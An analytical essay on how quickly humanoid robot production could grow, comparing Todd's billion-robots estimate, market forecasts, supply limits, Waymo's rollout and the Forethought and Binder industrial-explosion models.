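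According to Counterpoint, manufacturing and logistics took only 18% of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, and most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places. At 16,500 a quarter, manufacturers ship 66,000 humanoids a year. If the 18% share still applies, about 12,000 of them go to factories and warehouses.

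### Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an order-of-magnitude estimate of how fast production could grow once robots could do many manual jobs. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* he starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000 and an industry that makes perhaps 10,000 a year. The cost of solar energy has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of production, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction $b$, an increase in output from $Q_0$ to $Q$ changes the cost from $c_0$ to

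$$c = c_0\,(1-b)^{\log_2(Q/Q_0)}$$

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. With $b = 0.2$, the cost falls to about 11% of the original, or roughly $10,000, which Todd says is about what a car costs to make. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks the cost could fall tenfold again, to $1,000. He then doubles the estimate to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

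The result depends heavily on the 20% saving per doubling. After ten doublings, a robot would cost $60,000 if each doubling saved 5%, and $600 if each saved 40%. Todd doesn't really need his argument about materials, though, because growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion is 16.6 doublings, and a 20% saving on each would bring the cost to about $2,500 anyway.

Prices have so far fallen at least as fast as he assumed. At 66,000 robots a year, his formula gives a price of about $55,000 per robot. AgiBot had revenue of almost $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so its revenue was at most $31,000 per robot. But many of those robots are small machines for shows and guided tours, which are easier to make cheaply than a robot that lifts boxes all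 day.

If robots can replace workers and eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run, Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year. He expects lower demand if they are clumsy.

To find out whether anyone could build that many, he looks at the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories turned out half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make

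$$\frac{0.5 \times 135\ \text{billion kg}}{80\ \text{kg}} \approx 840\ \text{million robots a year}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that number might take less than five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. He also considers the case where car factories can't make robots and companies have to build new factories. Tesla often more than doubled its car production in a year, but even with output doubling every year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years.

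### Objections to converting car factories

Several readers objected that weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort, because a robot has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and each needs time on a machine. Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for this. Other readers pointed out that people would still want cars, and he replied that converting half the factories would yield half a billion robots. Together, the two corrections reduce 840 million robots to 210 million. That is still more than 3,000 times current output, so his order-of-magnitude argument holds.

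The supply of motors is a more serious problem. Unitree's G1 has 29 joints, each with its own motor. A billion such robots a year would need 29 billion motors, or about 320 for every car built today. Even 210 million robots would need almost 70 per car. A modern car has a few dozen small electric motors, mostly for undemanding tasks like moving a window or a seat. Converted car plants could supply buildings, metalworking and trained staff, but most of the motors and gears would have to come from factories that don't exist yet.

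A commenter under Todd's article, who seems to have manufacturing experience, says the bottleneck is usually the flow of materials and very rarely the factory itself. A shortage of a single part, such as memory chips, can shut a plant down. This is why car plants like Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg are surrounded by suppliers that make motors, pumps, seats and gauges, and those companies' own suppliers are farther out. The commenter adds that every robot will need calibration and a trial run before delivery, and expects the whole process to take 20 years.

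The argument about suppliers is convincing, and a statement from AgiBot supports it. The company told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and quality control are "entirely separate challenges". The commenter's comparison with semiconductor equipment is weaker. The commenter says robots are less like cars than like the $3 million chambers in which chips are made, which skilled workers still build by hand. But the commenter gives a humanoid 240 degrees of freedom, while a G1 with two hands as complex as those in the Mercedes-Benz trial would have about 73. Unitree sells its cheapest humanoid for $4,900, and three companies each shipped more than 4,000 humanoids last quarter, which they could hardly have built by hand in a laboratory.

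The wartime comparison only partly supports Todd's five-year timeline. One reader found that combat aircraft production grew roughly tenfold in the first one or two years, then slowed to about a doubling each year. The reader still thought robot production could grow from 10,000 to a billion in five years, which requires tenfold growth every year. Todd replied that this sounded like a lot and that the wartime factories hadn't quite managed it. He expects profit margins of 90–99% at first, which would be a huge incentive, but concedes that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.

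Applied to today's output, the wartime pattern gives 660,000 robots a year after one or two years. Another 10.6 doublings, at one a year, would bring the total time to about 12 years. This estimate may be too pessimistic. Aircraft production probably slowed partly because it was already using a large share of American industry. By contrast, 660,000 humanoids would weigh only about 0.04% as much as the world's annual output of cars, so robot makers could keep growing tenfold for longer before they ran out of factories to convert, as long as their suppliers kept up.

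Tesla is now trying a conversion on a small scale. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first production lines for Optimus in the California building where it used to make two car models. Elon Musk warned analysts that Tesla had never had a product harder to mass-produce than Optimus. Modern Robotics reports that Tesla aims to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. This schedule is slow by wartime standards, but Tesla doesn't yet have a robot that can do most manual jobs, so it has less reason to hurry than Todd's scenario assumes.

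Figure has increased production faster, from a very small base. CNMRA reports that the company went from one robot a day to one an hour in 120 days, which it describes as a 24-fold increase. But expected output is about 55 robots a week, so the real increase is roughly eightfold. Figure had delivered only 350 of the new model in total.

### How long fourteen doublings take

Growth from 66,000 robots a year to a billion is a factor of about 15,000, or nearly 14 doublings. If output multiplies by $g$ each year, the time in years is

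$$t = \frac{\log_2(10^9/66{,}000)}{\log_2 g} \approx \frac{13.9}{\log_2 g}$$

The table shows this for several growth rates. The forecast for 2026 is from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and the forecast to 2030 is from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | Years to a billion robots a year |
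|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, third quarter of 2026 | 4.5 times | 6.4 |
| Counterpoint, forecast for 2026 | 3.1 times | 8.5 |
| Wartime aircraft | 10 times in 18 months, then 2 times | 12 |
| Tesla's cars in good years, from Todd | 2 times | 14 |
| IDC, forecast to 2030 | 1.95 times | 14 |
| Many large companies over long periods, from Todd | 1.3 times | 37 |

In the fastest case, most of the robots would be less than a year old at the end, so the number of working robots would reach a billion only a few months after annual production did.

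The fastest rate may already be out of date. Counterpoint's figures imply an average of about 11,000 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 and 16,000 in the third quarter. If that growth continued for a year, output would multiply by about 2.7. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply a factor of 4.3 for the same period. The two firms agree on the level of production but not on how fast it is growing.

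Market analysts expect a marked slowdown. IDC forecasts a little over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. If shipments kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the industry would pass both figures around the beginning of 2028. Omdia thinks annual shipments could exceed a million by the early 2030s. The research firm Berg Insight forecasts 26 million a year by 2040 (AZoRobotics, *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040*, 2026). These forecasts don't contradict Todd's, because he assumes robots that can replace people and the analysts presumably don't.

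Growth is likely to slow if the robots stay much as they are. Parks, shops and research laboratories can use tens of thousands of humanoids, and perhaps a few million, but not a billion. A larger industry would also use up its suppliers' spare capacity for making motors and bearings, and would have to wait for them to build new plants. But if software suddenly made robots good at manual work, the industry would grow faster than its past growth suggests. Buyers would want far more robots than anyone could make, and converting existing factories would be worth almost any expense. Todd also thinks advanced AI and the robots themselves could speed up factory building, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 10.

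### Components, materials and electricity

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* predicts shortages of components that must perform very well, are made by few companies, and lack standardized designs. Precision gearboxes, hands, and the screws that drive some robots' limbs fit that description. Each humanoid maker designs its joints differently, so a supplier can't build one large plant for a standard part. That should become easier once a few designs dominate. Simpler robots would also need fewer of the scarce parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers component supply for robotic arms and wheeled robots as well as humanoids.

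The magnets in the motors look like the tightest material limit. The strongest magnets contain rare-earth metals, and China refines most of the world's supply. Assuming each robot needs 2 kilograms of magnets, building a billion robots a year would take 2 million tonnes, several times what the world now makes. Motors without rare earths exist, but they are usually heavier for the same torque, which is a particular problem in an arm or a finger.

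Even with spare and replacement batteries, building a billion robots a year seems more likely to roughly double demand for lithium than to take ten times the world's current production, a claim Todd has come across. He puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so it needs a battery of about 1.2 kilowatt-hours to work for four hours. A billion of those batteries hold as much energy as the batteries of 20 million electric cars at 60 kilowatt-hours each, which is about how many electric and plug-in hybrid cars the world bought in 2025.

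The same power figure gives the electricity that a billion robots would use if they worked around the clock:

$$10^9 \times 0.3\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \approx 2{,}600\ \text{TWh a year}$$

The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so this is about 9% of supply. It would be about 4% if the robots spent half their time cooling or waiting for work. Generation has recently grown by around 1,000 TWh a year, so supply could probably grow fast enough to power the first billion robots, although data centers need the same electricity.

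The total would almost triple if each robot also kept a 575-watt graphics card busy in a data center. If factories made a billion robots *a year* and each lasted three years, as Todd assumes, three billion would be working at once. Even without the graphics cards, they would use about 26% of the current electricity supply. Electricity is therefore unlikely to limit the early growth, but it could limit later growth if new power plants take longer to build than new robot factories.

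### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best available evidence of how long it takes to put robots to work once they are built. They are close to a perfect-software case, because human drivers had already shown that the vehicle could do the job. Automating control still took more than a decade, from 2009, when Google started the project that became Waymo, to 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

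Growth after that was slow at first and then fast. Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Weekly rides grew tenfold in 22 months, or about 3.5 times a year, which is not far below the current growth rate of humanoid shipments.

Growth since then is harder to measure. FutureSearch notes that Waymo still gave its weekly total as "over half a million" rides on November 17, 2026. But the distance its cars drove without a driver rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. If rides grew in proportion, Waymo would now provide roughly three-quarters of a million a week. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) gave a target of a million by the end of 2026. At their recent growth rate, the miles would slightly more than double in a year,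 so growth does seem to have slowed.

Sacra, an investor research site, puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in early November. At Todd's figure of 90 million cars a year, the world's factories build that many in 23 minutes, so a shortage of ordinary cars can't be keeping the fleet small. Cars with Waymo's sensors and computers are much scarcer, because the company installs that equipment at its own plant in Mesa, Arizona.

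The service has also had to expand city by city. In February Waymo (2026) said it served six large metropolitan areas and was preparing for over 20 more cities, including Tokyo and London. In October Waymo (2026) opened the service to everyone in San Antonio and San Diego, among other places. Each new city has its own roads, weather and rules, and the company needs a place to charge, clean and repair the cars.

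Robots could spread faster than this for three reasons. A robotaxi has to be extremely reliable before it carries its first passenger because a driving error can kill someone, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up. A warehouse owner can also run a robot in a fenced-off area without a city's permission. And robot makers can sell to thousands of companies that install the machines at the same time, while Waymo buys and runs its own fleet. Robots in homes and hospitals are more like cars, because their mistakes could hurt someone. Todd expects institutions to demand better-than-human performance from robots in some areas, and thinks this could limit demand for some years.

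In other ways, cars were easier to deploy than robots are. Driving is one job, done on roads that look much the same from one city to the next, while a general-purpose robot has to learn many jobs in buildings with different layouts, tools and products. Mechanics everywhere could also repair cars, whereas a humanoid that breaks down today may sit idle until a technician from its manufacturer arrives.

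Installation could limit deployment even if factories produced enough robots. AgiBot's G2 took 36 hours to integrate into a production line, which is fast for a current pilot. If each robot took one engineer that long, installing a billion robots would take 36 billion hours, or a year's work for 18 million engineers. If software could learn a new job well enough to cut installation to an hour, half a million engineers could install them all in a year.

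## What each view implies for economic forecasts

Today, people build robot factories and install the robots. Some forecasters ask what would happen if robots did this work too, so that automated factories could build more automated factories. They use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that might result, and they measure its speed by the robot doubling time, which is how long the stock of working robots takes to double.

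These forecasts depend on what limits robots now. If robots lack only intelligence, explosive growth could begin soon after the software arrives. If robots with that software still broke down often, cost too much or fumbled delicate work, growth would be much slower.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

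In the first stage, AI-directed human labor, AI does the planning and people do the physical work. A worker might wear a phone with its camera and microphone on so that an AI can give moment-to-moment advice. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: about 2x from bringing average workers closer to the best ones, 3x from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs. They round the product, 12, down to a tenfold increase in physical output. According to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, this could take only a few years.

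This stage doesn't need robots, so pessimism about robot hardware doesn't count against it. The tenfold figure looks too high for other reasons. The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how much factories would gain from better management. American plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant, and only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could plausibly fix. That leaves a gain of about 12%, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's factor of three. The two estimates may use different measures of productivity, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Workers also need machines, and the first part of the series implies that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double what the existing equipment produces.

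The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. A network of factories would make parts for the machines that make other machines, until the network as a whole, rather than any single robot, could reproduce without people. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar think the first doubling in this stage might take about one year. Later doublings would be faster, because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

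The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Such machines would have little in common with today's robots, so evidence about motors and grippers is almost no help in predicting when or whether they will arrive. The hardware dispute is mainly about the second stage.

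### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The one they trust more is based on how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) Dividing the capital by the value added gives 2.1 years.

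They then lengthen this estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out the cost of human labor, roughly half of the total, but they expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for that. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less. Without the management gain, which Binder's figures give reason to doubt, it would stay near two years.

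The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid would earn the cost of building another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it would do six times as much work and earn about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months.

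They consider five months too short, mainly because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the factory that made it. If owners spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, each robot bears a small share. But if the number of robots doubles in a year, the new robots have to pay for a whole new set of factories within that year, which makes this part of the cost ten times as high. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the robot's price that pays for factories and their equipment. The doubling time $T$, in years, then satisfies

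$$240{,}000\,T = 100{,}000\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,\frac{10}{T}\right]$$

With $\varphi = 0$, this gives the original doubling time of five months. The doubling time rises to 1.3 years if factories account for 30% of the price (an invented share), and to 2 years if they account for all of it.

Building faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require new factories within weeks. These two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, again to about a year or less, because they assume that human planning and office work make up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. At one point they conclude, less definitely, that early doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

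### Binder's input-output model

Binder looks at the whole economy rather than pricing a single robot. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The entry for aluminum, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining needed to make it. Other tables list the equipment and buildings in each industry. In 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points.

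The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $a$ dollars of materials, wears out $d$ dollars of capital, and requires a stock of $b$ dollars of capital. If the industry reinvests everything that remains, it grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{1-a-d}{b}$$

With invented values of $a = 0.5$, $d = 0.08$ and $b = 0.6$, output grows 70% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in $\ln 2/0.7 \approx 0.99$ years. With hundreds of industries, $a$, $d$ and $b$ become matrices, and the model gives the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

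Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Extra factories would be useless without extra workers. If companies could also manufacture robots to do the work, a lack of workers would no longer be a reason to build fewer factories.

The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 industries and adds one cost at a time. These are the results if factories run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance:

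| Costs included | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings only, with free labor | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Also robots and computers to replace workers | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Also harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 70% | 1.0 years |
| Also delays in building and installing | 59% | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption, at a rate economists often assume | 32% | 2.2 years |

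Binder writes that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would not significantly change the growth rate, but in his own technical results, growth falls from 79% to 46% a year when robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing. The doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. After ten years, output would have multiplied about 2,700 times at the lower costs and about 100 times at the higher costs. An economy that doubles every 18 months would still be an industrial explosion, so his broader point holds. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in his fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery make up more than a third.

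Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for this. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now and would have to be 17%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses a coarser model with 71 industries, machinery and metals double within months, but energy takes much longer because power plants are expensive and the energy industry is already large. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder checks this against Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That is 10 to 30 times IDC's forecast for the same year, which shows how much production depends on whether demand surges.

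Readers looked for shortages that industry averages might hide. In the discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and could be missing a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

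### What both forecasts assume about robots

Davidson and Hadshar assume that physical technology stays as it is today and that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. In the second route, the robots also do every physical task as well as a person. These assumptions are consistent only if today's robot bodies are already adequate. If a skilled operator with a perfect interface couldn't repair an engine with today's robot hands, an AI couldn't either.

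The sixfold productivity figure depends on an equally optimistic assumption about endurance. A robot that is available around the clock but spends half its time cooling or charging, and works at half human speed, does about 2,190 hours of human work a year, roughly one full-time job. It would earn $40,000 a year instead of $240,000, and a $100,000 robot would take two and a half years to earn enough to buy a copy of itself, not counting repairs.

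Binder's standard robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it hardly ever stops. Its AI runs in a data center, so the body needs no powerful computer. At half speed, a G1 with a 50% duty cycle costs 3.6 times as much per hour of work as this robot, and a Digit with its current charging pattern costs about 20 times as much. Binder's tenfold cost case therefore covers a cheap humanoid like the G1, if it can do the job, but not the Digit, which has the longest record of any humanoid in warehouses. Mass production could close that gap, as Binder expects.

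Binder says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already complete. His model therefore shows how fast an economy could grow with capable robots, but not when those robots will exist. A forum user who shared a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), similarly objected that the analysis shows an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

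### Wear and replacement

If robots wear out, some of each year's production only replaces losses. Suppose that factories make new robots in proportion to the existing stock, fast enough to double it in a year if none failed. Suppose also that robots fail at random after an average life of $L$ years. The net doubling time is then

$$T_{\text{net}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2 - 1/L}$$

With $L = 2$, the stock of robots grows by 69% a year before losses and loses 50% a year, so its net growth is 19% a year. It doubles in 3.6 years instead of one.

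| Average life | Doubling time if failures are random | Doubling time if every robot lasts exactly that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 26 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |

The last column is lower because it assumes robots fail only in old age, and most robots in a fast-growing stock are young. The real figure probably lies between the two columns. If the average life is below 1.44 years, the factories can't replace the losses and the stock shrinks.

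The assumed lives of two years for the G1 and five years for Digit lead to very different forecasts, and nobody has published measurements that would establish how long these robots last.

The wear calculation applies most directly to Davidson and Hadshar's second route, which doesn't account for robots wearing out. Their first route also leaves out replacement, but it covers all manufacturing capital, including buildings, which last much longer than robots. If 10% of that capital wore out each year, the initial 2.1 years would become 2.6.

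Binder's model already includes replacement, as $d$ in the formula. Equipment in his tables loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings lose 2–4%, so subtracting wear again would count it twice. Even if robots wear out faster than ordinary equipment, this would make little difference on his growth path, because robots are such a small share of output. If they lost 50% of their value a year instead of 15%, factories would have to build about 37% more of them, and their share of output would rise from 1.4% to about 1.9%. A robot's lifespan would matter more if robots also cost ten times as much.

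Running machines around the clock presumably also wears them out faster. In his main calculations, Binder assumes that a machine ages at the same yearly rate however hard it works. He reports that if wear instead rose in proportion to output, growth under round-the-clock operation with normal maintenance stops would be 2.5 percentage points lower.

Wear also becomes less important as robots get cheaper. If robot costs followed the average for the whole economy, they would halve by the time the stock had grown eightfold. In that case, the first three doublings would take 2.2 years in total without wear, and five years with random failures and an average life of two years. By then the factories would be adding robots so much faster than robots wore out that the next doubling would take less than ten months. Provided that the stock can grow at all, short-lived robots would delay an explosion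 by a few years rather than prevent it.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that a fast-growing economy should prefer cheap, short-lived equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years does most of its work after the economy has grown so much that one old machine hardly matters. Binder estimates that this change and others, such as removing offices and driver's cabs that no one needs, could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. But his limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built are an AI model's engineering estimates, not measurements. The argument also helps only if short-lived robots are cheaper, and a $70,000 hand that wears out in a year is both expensive and short-lived.

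### Would advanced AI fix the hardware?

Software good enough to run a factory could presumably also help design better robots, so a hardware limit might not last long. Inference Magazine doubts the limit would disappear quickly, citing the robot parts that the British agency ARIA is paying researchers to invent.

Besides the artificial skins, researchers are developing several kinds of artificial muscle. One, meant for finger joints, is made of layers with liquid droplets between electrodes, and the layers compress when the current is on. Another uses a rubbery material that contracts like muscle but needs a very high voltage. Other teams are trying to use fewer gearboxes, either by transmitting force with magnets or by using clutches that let several joints share one gearbox. Both approaches address the weakness of small geared motors.

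As with the skins, the magazine thinks AI would still depend on data from real experiments. Software researchers can test an idea entirely on a computer, but someone who designs a tendon has to make it, pull on it many times and see where it breaks. Very good AI would still need some rounds of this, though fewer, and building prototypes would then become the slow step.

The length of a durability test depends on how many movements the hardware must survive. A hand that closes every ten seconds, day and night, makes 6.3 million grasps in two years. A test rig that closes it once a second would take 73 days to make as many. Engineers could test a thousand designs side by side, but they couldn't test any one design much faster, because faster movement would heat the hand and might cause failures that normal use wouldn't. Five rounds of redesign would therefore take about a year, plus the time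 to make the prototypes. Showing that an artificial muscle lasts a billion movements, as natural muscle does, would take more than three years even at ten movements a second. Physical testing could delay better hands by a year or several years, but it is a weak reason to expect a delay of decades.

Better simulation could shorten hardware development, and Inference Magazine regards its quality as the crux. One test is whether a computer can work out the best arrangement of magnets in a robot's shoulder while trading off weight, durability and ease of manufacture. Simulation was good enough to teach robots to walk, but walking depends mostly on rigid bodies and well-understood motors. How a soft skin wears against cardboard depends on dust, heat and small flaws in the material, which are harder to simulate. Simulation will therefore probably speed up the design of motors and gears before it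 speeds up the design of skin.

Binder argues that growth doesn't have to wait for better robot hands, because the work can be redesigned to need less dexterity. This is easier in the industries that matter for growth, since a self-reproducing economy mostly needs construction, machining, metalworking and assembly. Robotic arms, cranes and self-driving excavators could do much of this work, even if robots still couldn't do jobs like childcare. His argument is weaker for maintenance and repair, where someone has to reach into a machine that has failed in an unexpected way, and the need for this work would grow with the number of machines.

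People could also do whatever robots can't, perhaps with AI directing them. If people have to do a share $h$ of the work, and everyone can move to those tasks, production can grow by a factor of $1/h$ before it runs out of people. Binder's figure of one task in twenty allows 4.3 doublings, but if poor robot hands leave a third of the work to people, production can double only 1.6 times. Even at one doubling a year, engineers would then have less than two years to improve the hands before growth slowed. Much of the disagreement between Binder and Brooks is about whether the share of work left to people is closer to a twentieth or a third.

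A reader of Inference Magazine describes a middle course in which people start by building the factories and running the experiments because the robots aren't good enough. Research, robots, energy and factories then improve one another, gradually at first, until the process no longer needs people. Until then, the reader thinks AI is best understood as multiplying ordinary economic growth. This account seems the most plausible because it doesn't require robots to be either useless or fully capable when the software arrives.

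### Three forecasts

A forecaster can divide the hardware dispute into three cases, according to what limits deployment when a software breakthrough arrives. In the first, software was the only limit, so robots already in service can do more work after an update. This can't last long, because factories make far too few robots to meet the demand for useful ones, and the economy would move into the third case. In the second, the software controls robots perfectly, but they still overheat, break or cost too much to justify for a single shift. In the third, every robot pays for itself, and buyers wait for factories to make more.

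The two views also differ on how much a head start matters. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a country that starts two years early has four times the production of its rival. If doubling takes 3.6 years, the same lead gives it only about 1.5 times as much. If production is the limit, a country with many factories could also overtake the one that made the software breakthrough. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. China already makes most of the world's humanoids, which would help it in an industrial race. Binder expects companies to compete for factory workers during the early boom, so those workers might do well for a while.

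| | Software binds | Cost and wear bind | Production binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of change | Little until the software improves, then a sudden start | Gradual, beginning at sites with two or three shifts | Soon after robots become profitable, at the pace of new factories |
| Speed after a software breakthrough | Fast for robots already in service, until supply runs out | Slow at first: with a two-year life, the stock doubles in about 2 to 3.6 years | Robot output grows perhaps 2 to 10 times a year, while energy takes 4 or 5 years to double |
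| Early signs | Robots learn new jobs without retraining, and intervention rates fall on unchanged bodies | Capable robots stay in pilots; buyers ask about repairs, warranties and the price of hands | Long waiting lists, rising prices for gearboxes and magnets, car plants switching to robots |
| Who gains first | AI developers and companies that already own robots | Makers of durable parts, repair firms, and suppliers of fixed arms and wheeled robots | Countries and companies with factories and parts, and for a time their human workers |
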